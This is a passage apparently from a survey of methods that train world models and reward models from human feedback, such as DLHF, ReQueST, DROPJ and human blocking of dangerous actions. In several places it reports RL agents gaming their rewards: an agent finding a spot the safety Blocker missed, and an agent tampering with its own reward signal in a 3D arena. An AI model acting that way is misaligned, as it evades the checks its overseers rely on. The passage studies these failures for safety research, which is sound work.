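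This doesn't always mean that the people were wrong. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) showed five volunteers each clip's total reward, and in some comparisons most of them still chose the lower-scoring clip because the other looked clumsy. A hand-written reward is only a guess at what people want. Predictions are different because what happens next determines whether they are correct.

Agents trained on human ratings can also do almost as well as agents trained on simulated ones, as in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), which trained reward models on ratings from eight people. The paper also cites a review which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the preference-based algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 with anyone other than themselves.

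### Training the transition model on preferences

Preferences normally train a reward model. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use them to train the transition model instead, which they call Dynamics Learning from Human Feedback (DLHF). The labeller sees two clips and picks the more realistic one. The method keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each clip's total reward with its log-likelihood under the world model:

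ℓ(clip) = Σₜ log T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

As with rewards, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labeller's choice. Since exp(ℓ) is the product of the step probabilities, the formula compares the model's probabilities for the two clips.

Suppose a model of a maze has learned that the agent can pass through a certain wall. In one clip, the agent passes through the wall in three steps, and the model gives each step a probability of 0.9. In the other, the agent takes three ordinary steps along a corridor, each with a probability of 0.8. The products are 0.9³ = 0.729 and 0.8³ = 0.512. The labeller picks the corridor clip. The formula gave that choice a probability of 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.729) = 0.41, so the loss is −log 0.41 = 0.89.

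Training then raises the log-probability of every corridor step and lowers that of every wall step, each with a force of 1 − 0.41 = 0.59. If later updates bring the probability of each corridor step to 0.9 and of each wall step to 0.6, the formula gives the right answer a probability of 0.77, so the loss is 0.26 and the force drops to 0.23.

The same arithmetic shows why a label has to mean "realistic" and not "successful". In an example that Bhamidipaty and colleagues draw, the clip that cuts through a wall reaches the goal in three steps, while the realistic clip takes seven. Someone asked which clip is better at the task may well pick the shorter one. In the worked example, this answer would give a loss of 0.53, and training would make the steps through the wall even more probable.

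People who give feedback in DLHF look only for gross errors, such as objects that pass through walls or vanish between frames, and don't have to judge fluid dynamics. As evidence that people can spot gross errors, Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite research showing that infants already expect objects to be solid and to persist. They also cite WorldModelBench, a set of 67,000 human annotations in which people reliably recognised physical violations in generated videos.

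Even with correct labels, the formula has two weaknesses. One is that it depends only on the ratio between the two clips' probabilities. If training cut the probability of each corridor step to 0.4 and each wall step to 0.1, the formula would give the right answer a probability of 0.98, even though the model now assigns the corridor clip a lower probability than before.

Rare events are the other weakness. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in one of every 100 similar situations. For the model to learn this frequency from comparisons, labellers would have to choose the pedestrian clip as the more realistic one about 1% of the time. If they sensibly pick the likelier clip every time, the predicted probability of a pedestrian will fall towards zero. The experiments barely test this, because most of the games have no randomness.

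### How many labels it takes

The first experiment trained models from scratch on four puzzle games. The oracle knew the true next state and picked whichever candidate was closer to it. After a million labels, the models were about as accurate as models trained on 1,000 observed transitions, or better. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, the errors were 0.0181 and 0.0198 respectively. On a five-by-five sliding puzzle, the model trained on labels was far more accurate, with an error of 0.01 against 0.66, so the ratio of a thousand labels per transition is only rough. Labels are still a poor substitute wherever developers can record transitions safely, because a label only shows which of two candidates is closer, while an observed transition shows the whole next board.

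RENEW, the second method in the paper, tries to spend labels where the model needs them. It starts from a model already trained on recordings and keeps three copies of it. How much the copies disagree about a step serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The method then repeats a cycle:

1. It samples starting states in proportion to the copies' disagreement, and picks actions at random.
2. It draws two or more candidate next states from the model.
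3. The oracle picks the best candidate, which yields one label for each candidate it beats.
4. The model trains on these labels, and the method recomputes the disagreement.

In practice each clip is a single step, since errors that build up over a longer clip make the comparison less informative. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared RENEW with uniform queries, which start from states chosen evenly:

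| Test | Labels | Before | Uniform queries | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding puzzle, 3 × 3 (error) | 100,000 | 1.320 | 0.419 | 0.207 |
| Sliding puzzle, 5 × 5 (error) | 100,000 | 3.966 | 1.819 | 1.689 |
| Sokoban (error) | 100,000 | 0.0377 | 0.0428 | 0.0257 |
| Maze, 10 × 10 (accuracy) | 1,600 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| Maze, 20 × 20 (accuracy) | 1,600 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |
| Mountain Car (error) | 100,000 | 0.0162 | 0.0004 | 0.0050 |
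| Acrobot (error) | 100,000 | 39.48 | 15.09 | 18.59 |

In Sokoban, 100,000 correct labels made the model worse when the queries were uniform. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that training on the model's own inaccurate candidates overwrote predictions that had been right, a form of catastrophic forgetting. RENEW mostly leaves those predictions alone because the copies already agree on them.

The maze result is the most encouraging for human labelling. At seven seconds each, 1,600 comparisons would take about three hours. If errors occurred independently at each step, raising accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2% would increase the share of error-free 16-step rollouts from 12% to 63%.

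RENEW did worse than uniform queries on the last two tasks, driving a car up a hill and swinging up a two-link pendulum, both of which have continuous states. Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute this to small state spaces, which uniform queries cover well, and to disagreement predicting error less reliably when states are continuous. Later experiments give other reasons to distrust disagreement as a danger signal. RENEW also gained little when models learned from scratch, probably because an untrained model is uncertain nearly everywhere.

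No person labelled anything in these experiments, and nobody trained or ran a policy in the repaired models. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and disagreement, both of which fell in the mazes. A planner would then plausibly find less to exploit, but the experiments don't show this. A ten-by-ten maze with four moves per cell has at most 400 transitions, so 97.2% accuracy could still leave about 11 wrong ones, and a planner could exploit even one if it opened a short cut.

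The oracle's labels were also finer-grained than a person's would be. It could rank two wrong boards by their distance from the right one, where a person might say only that both are wrong. Bhamidipaty and colleagues concede that, with such an oracle, DLHF is in effect a weaker form of supervised learning. The most useful next experiment would repeat the maze repair with human labels and then run a planner in the repaired model.

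### Large video models use a learned judge

Developers of large video models also use preferences to improve predictions, but they usually train a scorer on those preferences and then use its scores to train the model. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes a two-billion-parameter model trained this way for 256 steps. The scorer rates how well a video matches its text prompt and the quality of its motion and picture. The scores rose by a large margin, and human voters also preferred the new videos.

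None of these three ratings directly measures whether the video follows the robot's actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training* (2025) therefore drops human preferences. A second network infers the actions from the generated video, and the world model receives a reward when they match the actions it was given. This penalizes a model that ignores its input, but it can miss physical errors in a video that follows every command, such as a gripper passing through a table.

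*WorldPhy* (2026) uses a scorer trained for robot videos to judge physical plausibility. The scorer predicted people's choices better than other scorers did, but the test had only 50 pairs of videos, so the 95% margin of error on an accuracy can be as large as 14 percentage points. A learned scorer also adds errors that the world model can learn to exploit. DLHF avoids this by using the world model's own likelihood as the score.

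### Learning rewards inside a learned model

More commonly, people teach a reward using clips that the world model produces, without changing the model's predictions. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) tested this with a method called MoP-RL in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*. Earlier methods either assumed an accurate simulator or had the robot try out behaviours in the real world for people to compare.

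MoP-RL first collects experience and fits a transition model. In the harder tasks, a curiosity bonus encourages the agent to explore unfamiliar states. The agent then plans by the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, simulates them, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, samples new sequences close to them, and repeats. MoP-RL also uses the simulated clips in its questions. Clips from early rounds of the search vary widely, while clips from the last round show the behaviour the agent currently predicts people want, so errors in the learned reward soon show up in the questions. MoP-RL uses several reward networks to estimate which pairs of clips would reveal most about the true reward.

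People can also begin training the reward model with a few imperfect demonstrations. MoP-RL trains a policy to imitate them, runs it inside the world model with increasing amounts of random noise, and assumes that noisier runs are worse. This produces ranked clips without asking people more questions or running the policy in the real world.

The labeller was a program that never made mistakes and skipped close comparisons. Given 60 comparisons in a simple maze, MoP-RL succeeded in all 16 test runs after 30 training runs, or after 18 if it also had two demonstrations. PEBBLE, a leading method without a world model, needed 200 training runs. When the agent saw the maze only as images and had 1,000 comparisons, MoP-RL succeeded 25% of the time, or 69% with ten demonstrations, while PEBBLE never succeeded. Liu and colleagues had to adapt PEBBLE to images themselves, so it might do better with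 a different adaptation. In a third task, a simulated arm had to scratch a person's itch without pressing too hard. MoP-RL averaged −26.9 points after eight training runs, and PEBBLE averaged −46.1 after 100.

These counts exclude the runs used to train the transition model. In the simple maze, that training took 1,000 runs, while PEBBLE's warm-up took 150, bringing the totals to 1,030 for MoP-RL and 350 for PEBBLE. Liu and colleagues argue that the same transition model can serve many users, and this reuse could save runs. If both methods reuse their first phase, their totals are equal at the fifth user. In the image maze, MoP-RL used fewer runs than PEBBLE even in total.

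Liu and colleagues call the approach safer because the agent can show someone a bad plan without executing it. This benefit applies to the questions but not to the exploration phase, which takes place in the real environment, and giving a curiosity bonus to a robot arm next to a person is risky. They report the average reward on the itch task, not how often the arm pressed too hard, and they leave safety-critical tasks, noisy labels and tests with people to future work.

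In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) removed the exploration phase. Their method, Sim-OPRL, learns its transition model only from existing recordings. It lowers the predicted reward where copies of the transition model disagree, so that it doesn't waste questions on events the model can't predict. It requests preference labels where copies of the reward model disagree about behaviour that could turn out to be the best.

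In a simulation of patients with sepsis, Sim-OPRL needed about 225 comparisons to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. A method that chose the most uncertain pairs from the recordings needed 642. A method that could try treatments in the true simulator needed 75, which gives some idea of how many extra comparisons an imperfect model requires.

Pace and colleagues also prove that errors in the transition model increase the amount of human feedback needed. Let ε be the acceptable shortfall, and ε_T the shortfall that would remain if the reward were known perfectly. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to 1/(ε − ε_T)². If ε is 20 points, a model with an ε_T of 15 needs nine times as many comparisons as one with an ε_T of 5. If ε_T is more than 20, the guarantee does not hold for any number of comparisons.

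Scripted labels can be difficult to produce when the world model predicts images. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* used people because the simulator's reward function doesn't apply to states generated by a world model. Delays are also a problem for human labellers but not for a program. In the same paper, ReQueST took more than three minutes to compute each 50-step clip, and a person would have had to wait that long for every clip.

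### Changing predictions by describing the world

Each comparison gives a model only one bit of feedback. In *Language-Guided World Models*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) instead built a model that changes its predictions when someone describes the world to it. In their example, a person tells a robot that the floor is slippery. If this changes the shared world model, the robot can become more careful in every task it practises in that model. Without a world model, someone would have to retrain each of the robot's policies separately.

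They tested the idea in Messenger, a game on a ten-by-ten grid. The player has to fetch a message and deliver it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. Twelve kinds of character, such as a mage, a ferry or a whale, can fill these roles, and each may chase the player, flee or stay still. A short manual describes the three characters in each game. Fetching the message earns half a point, and delivering it earns one more. A player who touches the enemy, or touches the goal without the message, loses a point and the game ends.

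The model was trained on about 100,000 recorded episodes, together with their manuals, to predict what happens next. It had to learn what the descriptions meant from the recordings. For each character, the model first finds the sentence that names it, then extracts the words about its role and movement and attaches them to that character. A standard transformer has to learn this two-step procedure by itself, and it did so in some training runs but not in others.

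The hardest test games combined characters that had never appeared together and gave each at least one new role or movement. When the model predicted that the player would gain or lose points, it was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the standard transformer and 15% for a model that ignored the manual. That last model had learned patterns from the recordings, and in one game it mistook a whale carrying the message for an enemy.

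Zhang and colleagues then simulated an agent that discusses its plans before acting. The agent had never seen the test game and couldn't practise in it, so it trained a policy inside its world model. An expert program labelled the best action at each step of the imagined plan, much as in DAgger. Agents with and without language got the same kind of help from the expert, but only the language-guided model could read the manual. In the real game, the average scores with this form of training were:

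| Test games | Model that ignores the manual | Language-guided model |
|---|---|---|
| New combinations of characters | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| New roles or movements | −0.41 | 0.96 |
| Both | −0.21 | 0.62 |

In the hardest games, when the agent instead copied complete plans from a weaker expert, the language-guided score dropped to 0.13, with a margin of error that includes zero. A correct description of the world helps less when the agent learns to act from poor examples.

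Unlike DLHF, this kind of correction doesn't change the network's weights. The manual is an input to the model, so adding a sentence to it changes the predictions. The correction can't cause catastrophic forgetting, and deleting the sentence undoes it, though the policy still needs retraining.

The "human feedback" in the experiment was the game's manual, which the agent received once, before training. Nobody reviewed the agent's plans and explained the mistakes in them. The network also received each character's position and identity separately, so it did not have to find them in an image. Every manual was complete and correct, whereas a person who watches a robot's plan will describe only the one thing that looks wrong, and may describe it inaccurately. A model that follows descriptions well will also follow false ones, so if someone mistakenly says that the enemy carries the message, the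 agent will practise running towards the enemy.

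## Experiments in which people judge simulated behaviour

Experiments that use people instead of scripted labellers have to count hours of work and cope with unplanned mistakes. In an early approach without a world model, a person watched an agent learn a game and stopped it whenever it was about to do something dangerous.

### Blocking dangerous actions during training

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this arrangement on three Atari games, slowed down so that a person could follow every frame. Two of the researchers did the watching. At each step the agent proposes an action. If the action looks catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of the usual reward. The system records every proposal and whether the person blocked it. After about 4.5 hours, a neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate these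 decisions and takes over for the rest of training.

They chose three outcomes to treat as catastrophes: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defences in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A person could prevent each of these at the last moment, so the overseers needed to recognise danger but didn't have to play well.

Left alone, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. Agents trained with a heavy penalty but no blocking never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to catastrophic forgetting. Even an agent that had mastered the game under the Blocker's protection attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes. The attempts stopped when the researchers switched off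 learning and made the agent always choose its most probable action. An agent that avoids a danger stops collecting examples of it, and further training can then erase what it learned, so the Blocker has to stay in place permanently.

Road Runner was harder because an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level instead of facing the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited for the coyote there, where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. This resembles model exploitation, except that the error was in the safety component. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes among the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. At the lower rate,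 another 16 million frames would still include about 1,600 deaths.

Labour was the other obstacle. The time a person has to watch is

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, the labelling time was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples, or about 4.4 hours. Attempts were this frequent because the agent was a beginner. Once it had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 showed an attempt, and collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days of continuous watching. Training a Blocker therefore takes longer when the agent is more careful. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents of the time needed about 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, Saunders and colleagues estimated that the labelling would take at least a year.

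They suggested a world model as one remedy. An agent that learned one from safe experience might predict which actions are catastrophic without trying them, just as chemists avoid some substances that nobody has ever been exposed to.

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, combined blocking with a learned transition model in two small grid worlds, one with a fire to avoid and one on an island surrounded by water. Their agent explores at random for 50 episodes, fits the model, and plans with it for another 150. The successful episodes give a policy a head start, and the policy then trains by trial and error for 1,000 more. A person blocks dangerous moves for at most the first 1,000 steps, after which a learned blocker takes over. They counted the catastrophes during training:

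| Training method | Fire world | Island |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error alone | 162 | 188 |
| Trial and error with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| World model without blocker | 49 | 100 |
| World model with blocker | 7 | 22 |

In both worlds, the world model prevented at least as many catastrophes as the blocker. Planning also produced better training data for the blocker. On the island, a blocker trained on 1,000 steps of the planner's behaviour caught every dangerous move in a held-out test, while one trained on the other agent's behaviour caught 96%. The agent still ended up in the water 22 times during training.

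Human intervention has since become common in robotics. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), most methods that use it still rely on the operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. The paper's system gives these jobs to a second learned agent and keeps human takeover as a fallback.

### ReQueST: questions about imagined behaviour

A person who blocks actions has to watch the agent in the real environment, and can only comment on dangers that the agent approaches. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method that instead trains a reward model on people's judgements of simulated behaviour.

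The method first learns a generative model from recordings. This consists of a distribution over starting states and a transition model. A clip's probability, p(clip), is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probabilities of its steps. ReQueST then searches for the clip that maximises

J(clip) + λ log p(clip)

The first term, J, measures how useful the clip would be as a question. The second is the realism term. The search starts from some clip and repeatedly adjusts its states and actions in whatever direction raises the total. ReQueST runs a separate search for each of four aims, which produced different clips in a driving game:

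| Aim of the search | Typical clip | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted reward | The car drives along the road and takes a bend | Find behaviour that the reward model overrates |
| Lowest predicted reward | The car leaves the road as fast as it can | Collect examples of danger |
| Most uncertain reward | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down | Clarify the boundary between good and bad |
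| Greatest novelty | The car stands still | Cover behaviour missing from the data |

The constant λ sets the balance between usefulness and realism. When λ is zero, the search can produce sequences that no real actions would cause and that a person may not understand. If λ is too high, the clips resemble the recordings and provide little new information. In the driving game, even high values produced incomprehensible clips at first, so Reddy and colleagues changed the search to start from a real image and keep every later frame close to the transition model's predictions.

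The labeller marks each step of a clip as good, unsafe or neutral. Four neural networks, which start from different random weights, learn to predict these labels. Their disagreement provides the uncertainty estimate, and their average prediction determines the reward. The researchers choose how many points each label is worth. In the driving game, a good step is worth 10 points, an unsafe one −1 and a neutral one 0. In a navigation task, the values are 1, −10 and 0. If the networks give a step a 70% chance of being good, 20% of being unsafe and 10% of being neutral, it earns 6.8 points with the driving game's values and −1.3 with the navigation task's.

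After each batch of labels, the networks retrain and the searches start again. People also use the clips to decide when to stop. If the highest-reward clips look good, the lowest-reward clips look bad, and people also find the uncertain ones hard to judge, the reward model is probably ready. The agent then uses it for model predictive control.

A program supplied all the labels in these first experiments. In the navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started in the lower left corner, far from the trap, during training, and in the upper right corner, close to the trap, during testing. At first the reward model always gave higher rewards for moving further up and to the right, and the highest-reward clips exposed this mistake before the agent could act on it. With ReQueST, the reward model eventually classified every unsafe state correctly, and the agent never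 entered the trap. When the program labelled only behaviour from the training environment, the agent entered the trap 75% of the time.

Reddy and colleagues deliberately made the test differ from training. Without that difference, ReQueST did no better than the alternatives, and sometimes worse. They also wrote the transition model for this task by hand, and each question was about a single jump to a point on the map, so the perfect result is weak evidence about learned world models. The driving game, Car Racing, was a better test because the model had to learn from images. ReQueST again outperformed methods that used feedback only on real behaviour. Removing the lowest-reward clips reduced its performance most, since the other searches rarely produced examples of danger.

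### Paid contractors in a 3D world

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the test with people in place of the program. Their agent sees a 3D arena from its own viewpoint and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

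Twenty paid contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena while trying to avoid danger, and these 160 hours of work produced the recordings for the world model. Judging imagined clips took only 10 hours. A contractor drew a curve with the mouse to show how good each moment was, from −1 to 1, instead of labelling steps. The first 500 curves were for clips of random behaviour, and the next 200 were for clips that the current reward model scored especially high or low.

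An agent trained by ordinary trial and error fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST reduced falls during training by a factor of 3 to 20, depending on the size of the arena. All the remaining falls were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. The finished ReQueST agent rarely fell, but it ate only two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent ate all three.

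Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole process, including the human judgements. The finished agent was about as safe as before, although its world model had been trained without any examples of falls. This worked because the contractors drew low values whenever the agent came close to the edge. Not every danger has such a border; Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where the situation is safe until the gripper opens.

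An agent that followed the contractors' reward curves exactly would walk up to an apple and stay there, because the contractors rewarded closeness. The researchers therefore added a rule to the reward that gave 100 points when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, which usually meant that the agent had eaten the apple. The curves were still much more useful than labels of good, unsafe and neutral. With those labels, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten.

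A second version of the arena tests whether an agent will interfere with its own reward signal. The ordinary agent's reward depends on the distance between two red blocks. That agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high for the rest of the episode, and mostly ignored the apples. ReQueST's agent got its reward from the learned model, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks. It was the only agent that did the task. It still touched the blocks, more often than the other agent fell off the edge, particularly in small arenas where they were hard to avoid. This defence also depends on people recognising interference. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may interfere in ways that people can't recognise.

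### A few minutes of demonstrations

In Rahtz and colleagues' experiment, people spent 16 times as long supplying data for the world model as judging behaviour. Staley, Goel and colleagues (2024) needed far less human data in *Agent-Centric Human Demonstrations Train World Models* because the agent collected most of it. They started from DreamerV3, which trains its policy on imagined rollouts that begin at recorded moments. Early in training, one of the researchers played the game for 1,000 steps at a time, which took two to three minutes, and the system added the play to its recordings. The policy never imitated the human actions, but it benefited indirectly because the world model learned what leads to a reward and many imagined rollouts began close to one.

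In one game, the agent receives a reward only after it visits five coloured pads in the right order, which rarely happens by chance. With 9 to 18 minutes of human play, it reached half the maximum score after about 60,000 steps on average. Without human play, it needed about 400,000 steps, and only three of ten training runs reached that score. In a maze where the agent has to find coloured targets, it learned about four times faster with human play. A policy that imitated the same demonstrations directly never earned a reward in either game.

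Staley and colleagues argue that this approach tolerates clumsy demonstrations, since the world model can learn from any behaviour and the policy doesn't copy the mistakes. They did not test this with deliberately poor players, and all the demonstrators were researchers who knew the games well. They suggest that people could also demonstrate harmful states, but their experiments contained no hazards. An agent that learns in fewer steps has fewer chances to cause harm, but this one still learned by trial and error in the real game. Rahtz and colleagues used 160 hours of human exploration to avoid this.

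### DROPJ: playing inside the world model

People can also supply imagined behaviour themselves. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, in *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, replaced ReQueST's search for clips with a person who plays inside the world model. They call their method DROPJ, and *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* adds further tests of it. Both papers use Car Racing, where the original game stands in for reality and the world model is a learned copy of it. The method has four steps:

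1. The world model learns from 600 recorded episodes, in which a person drove mostly on the road but sometimes left it.
2. A person drives inside the world model with the arrow keys, watching its predictions on a screen. They explore and deliberately drive onto the grass.
3. The method shows the person random pairs of 20-step clips from this drive and asks whether each clip is safe. Only if both are safe does it ask which is better.
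4. The car uses model predictive control with the world model and the reward model learned from these answers. It replans every four steps and compares 15 simple action sequences, each 15 steps long, such as braking or turning for ten steps and then going straight.

Ten half-minute drives, or five minutes of play, were enough. ReQueST's best model by return and safety together needed 75 synthesised clips, and the person waited about 242 minutes for them to be computed. For return alone, 45 clips and 145 minutes of waiting would have been enough. DROPJ's 500 comparisons then took about 66 minutes. These times exclude the original recordings, which would have taken another five hours if each episode lasted as long as an imagined one.

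Play also produced more varied clips than the search did. When both kinds of clip received the same simple labels, the car trained on human play earned a higher return, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.06, one-sided test). The reduction in waiting time is much clearer than the gain in performance. The idea may also suit robots, and later researchers let people take over inside a model of a real robot's task.

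The safety answers affect training through the label μ, the probability that the reward model should learn to give to the first clip being better. With p as the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula currently gives, the penalty is

loss = −μ log p − (1 − μ) log(1 − p)

If only the first clip is safe, μ is 1, the weight for safety reasons. If both are safe and the person prefers the first, μ is 0.75, the weight for ordinary reasons, such as driving further. If the clips tie or both are unsafe, μ is 0.5.

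These weights affect how far training separates the two clips' rewards. With a label of 0.75, the loss is lowest when the first clip's total reward is about 1.1 points (the natural logarithm of 3) higher than the second's, and training shrinks any larger gap. With a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so a difference in safety can end up affecting the reward much more than a difference in speed.

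Kazantzidis and colleagues trained reward models with many combinations of weights. The return counts 10 points for each new patch of road and subtracts 1 for each step off it:

| Weight of ordinary reasons | Weight of safety reasons | Mean return | Steps on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,423 | 6.3% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2,034 | 1.1% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2,097 | 0.0% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1,986 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.75 | −689 | 78.8% |

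The setting in the first row is almost the same as using plain preferences with ties allowed. Compared with that setting, the standard weights in the third row lowered the return by about 13% and reduced driving on grass from about 63 steps in every 1,000 to practically none. The cars trained with these weights slowed down before bends, while the others often kept going and ran briefly onto the grass or spun. An agent trained by ordinary trial and error reached a return of about 2,800 but drove on grass for roughly 50,000 steps while learning.

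A harder version of the game adds potholes and other cars. The person also names the worst hazard in each pair of clips, and each hazard has its own weight. In a version with potholes but no other cars, when potholes had slightly less weight than grass, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Reversing the weights had the opposite effect. When collisions with other cars had less weight, the car hit more potholes too, because the collisions pushed it into them. With all the hazards present, neither equal weights nor a lower weight for ordinary reasons was better on every measure.

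### What the theorem about safety reasons proves

Kazantzidis and colleagues also offer a theorem stating that reward models trained with safety reasons prioritise safe behaviour over other objectives. In the proof, they measure how strongly each comparison pushes on the reward model as |p − μ|, the distance between the model's current prediction p and the label μ. When the model is undecided (p = 0.5), this push is 0.5 for a safety comparison and 0.25 for an ordinary one. They conclude that training puts more pressure on the model to get safety right.

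Safety comparisons get more weight in the loss, at least while the model is uncertain, but this does not guarantee that the finished reward model ranks safety first. An ordinary comparison can even exert more force than a safety comparison. Once p reaches 0.9 in favour of the better clip, a safety comparison pushes with a force of only 0.1, while an ordinary one pushes back with a force of 0.15.

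The number of comparisons also matters. Suppose a short cut across the grass looks bad in 10 safety comparisons, while 30 ordinary comparisons favour a feature it shares, such as high speed. For an undecided model, the safety comparisons add up to a force of 5 and the ordinary ones to 7.5. The proof sets no minimum share of safety comparisons.

The labels also can't express how serious a violation is. When both clips are unsafe, the method records a tie without asking which is worse. A car that touches the grass with one wheel and a car that drives across a field can therefore receive the same label, and training pushes their rewards together. (In the version with several hazards, a person can still choose between two unsafe clips.)

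The theorem covers only the reward model, but a safe car also needs correct predictions. The conference paper says that the reward model will "inherently" put safety first, but the later proof adds the condition that predictions are uncertain. The driving results are better evidence than the theorem that the method works, because they test the reward model and world model together.

### Wrong answers and changed colours

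*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* tested how much DROPJ depends on careful labelling by corrupting some of the answers and retraining the reward models. It calls a comparison critical if at least one clip is unsafe. When 60% of the non-critical answers were wrong, the DROPJ car lost some return but still almost never drove on grass, while cars trained on plain preferences got much worse. An error in a non-critical answer does limited damage in DROPJ because it changes a label only within the range from 0.25 to 0.75.

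Errors in critical answers were far more harmful. The car was somewhat robust when up to 10% of these answers were wrong, but its safety collapsed above 15%.

The two percentages differ more than the numbers of wrong answers they represent, because critical comparisons are more common. In a set of 600 comparisons that two people labelled, 325 were critical, 103 were not, and both people skipped the rest. With that mix, 60% of the non-critical answers would be about 62 answers, and 15% of the critical ones would be about 49. So DROPJ tolerates wrong answers where they matter least, without tolerating many more in total.

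The two labellers usually agreed about safety. Among comparisons that both answered, they disagreed on 2% of the critical ones and 23% of the others. The 2% excludes 32 critical comparisons that only one of them answered, often because they judged the world model's errors differently. A car trained on the second labeller's answers earned about the same return and also stayed off the grass, but it drove closer to the edge of the road. The researchers think the second labeller accepted more borderline clips as safe.

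Skipping keeps confusing clips out of the training data, but it also leaves the reward model without human feedback on them. Both people skipped 172 of the 600 comparisons, some because the images contained things that could not happen in the game. The planner may still encounter such predictions. Skalse and colleagues identified this problem for impossible transitions, and here it arises even though people judge imagined clips. An "unrealistic" label would at least record that something was wrong.

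The researchers also changed the game after training. The car coped when either the grass or the road had a new colour, but did much worse when both changed. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned to associate grey with safety and green with danger, so it could no longer distinguish good plans from bad ones when both colours were gone. People had answered correctly about grass, but their answers could not indicate which property of grass mattered. On narrower roads, the car prioritised staying on the tarmac above all else, and in very sharp bends it sometimes stopped.

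When the world model was trained on 25 recorded episodes instead of 600, it could barely reproduce a bend. DROPJ still drove well and mostly avoided the grass after the person had played and labelled again. With 10 episodes, DROPJ could no longer plan usefully.

### What car games and a few labellers can show

Experiments of this size are good at comparing methods. If the same person labels the same clips for two methods, that person's skill affects both, and the game can count every step the car spends on grass. The experiments also give a realistic idea of the work involved, whether five minutes of play, an hour of comparisons or 160 hours of careful exploration. Failures are informative too, because if the car gets lost when grass and road change colour in a simple game, there is little reason to expect the same reward model to work in snow.

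These experiments can't show how much people differ. Two of the researchers trained the Blocker, and researchers provided all of Staley and colleagues' demonstrations. A single contractor drew the curves in each round of the 3D study. DROPJ's two labellers understood the instructions equally well, but their disagreement about borderline clips still changed where the car drove. Someone who doesn't know the game, or who has been labelling for a whole working day, might reach the 15% error rate at which DROPJ failed.

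Driving on grass is also an unusually convenient hazard to study, because it is visible in a single image, it happens often, and the car can usually return to the road. A labeller can see hundreds of examples in an hour and quickly learn to recognise them. A pedestrian hidden behind a parked van has none of these advantages, and may never appear in the recordings or while a person is playing inside the world model.

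The final tests by Kazantzidis and colleagues were also short, with ten episodes per car. A car that stayed off the grass in all ten could still drive onto it in up to 26% of future episodes, at 95% confidence.

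## Robot trials that learn from human takeovers

Takeovers require more work from the operator on a real robot than in a car game. The operator has to watch attempts that can last several minutes, stay ready to take over, and often put everything back in place afterwards. Researchers therefore try to train on the whole recording, including the long stretches in which the operator does not intervene.

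### What a takeover records

Suppose a robot has to push a screwdriver bit into its holder. It picks up the bit at a slight angle and presses it against the rim for several seconds. An operator takes over, straightens the bit, pushes it in and hands back control. The operator's movements show how to recover from a situation the robot got itself into. The timing of the takeover suggests that the robot did something wrong shortly before. The robot worked without help for the rest of the recording, which is weak evidence that it was doing well, since the operator may have missed a mistake.

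Like DAgger's labels, takeovers cover the situations the robot's own policy leads to, which ordinary demonstrations rarely contain. They can also improve a world model. *WALL-SS* (2026), a paper on a video world model for robots, warns that a model trained almost entirely on successful grasps can learn that closing the gripper attaches the object.

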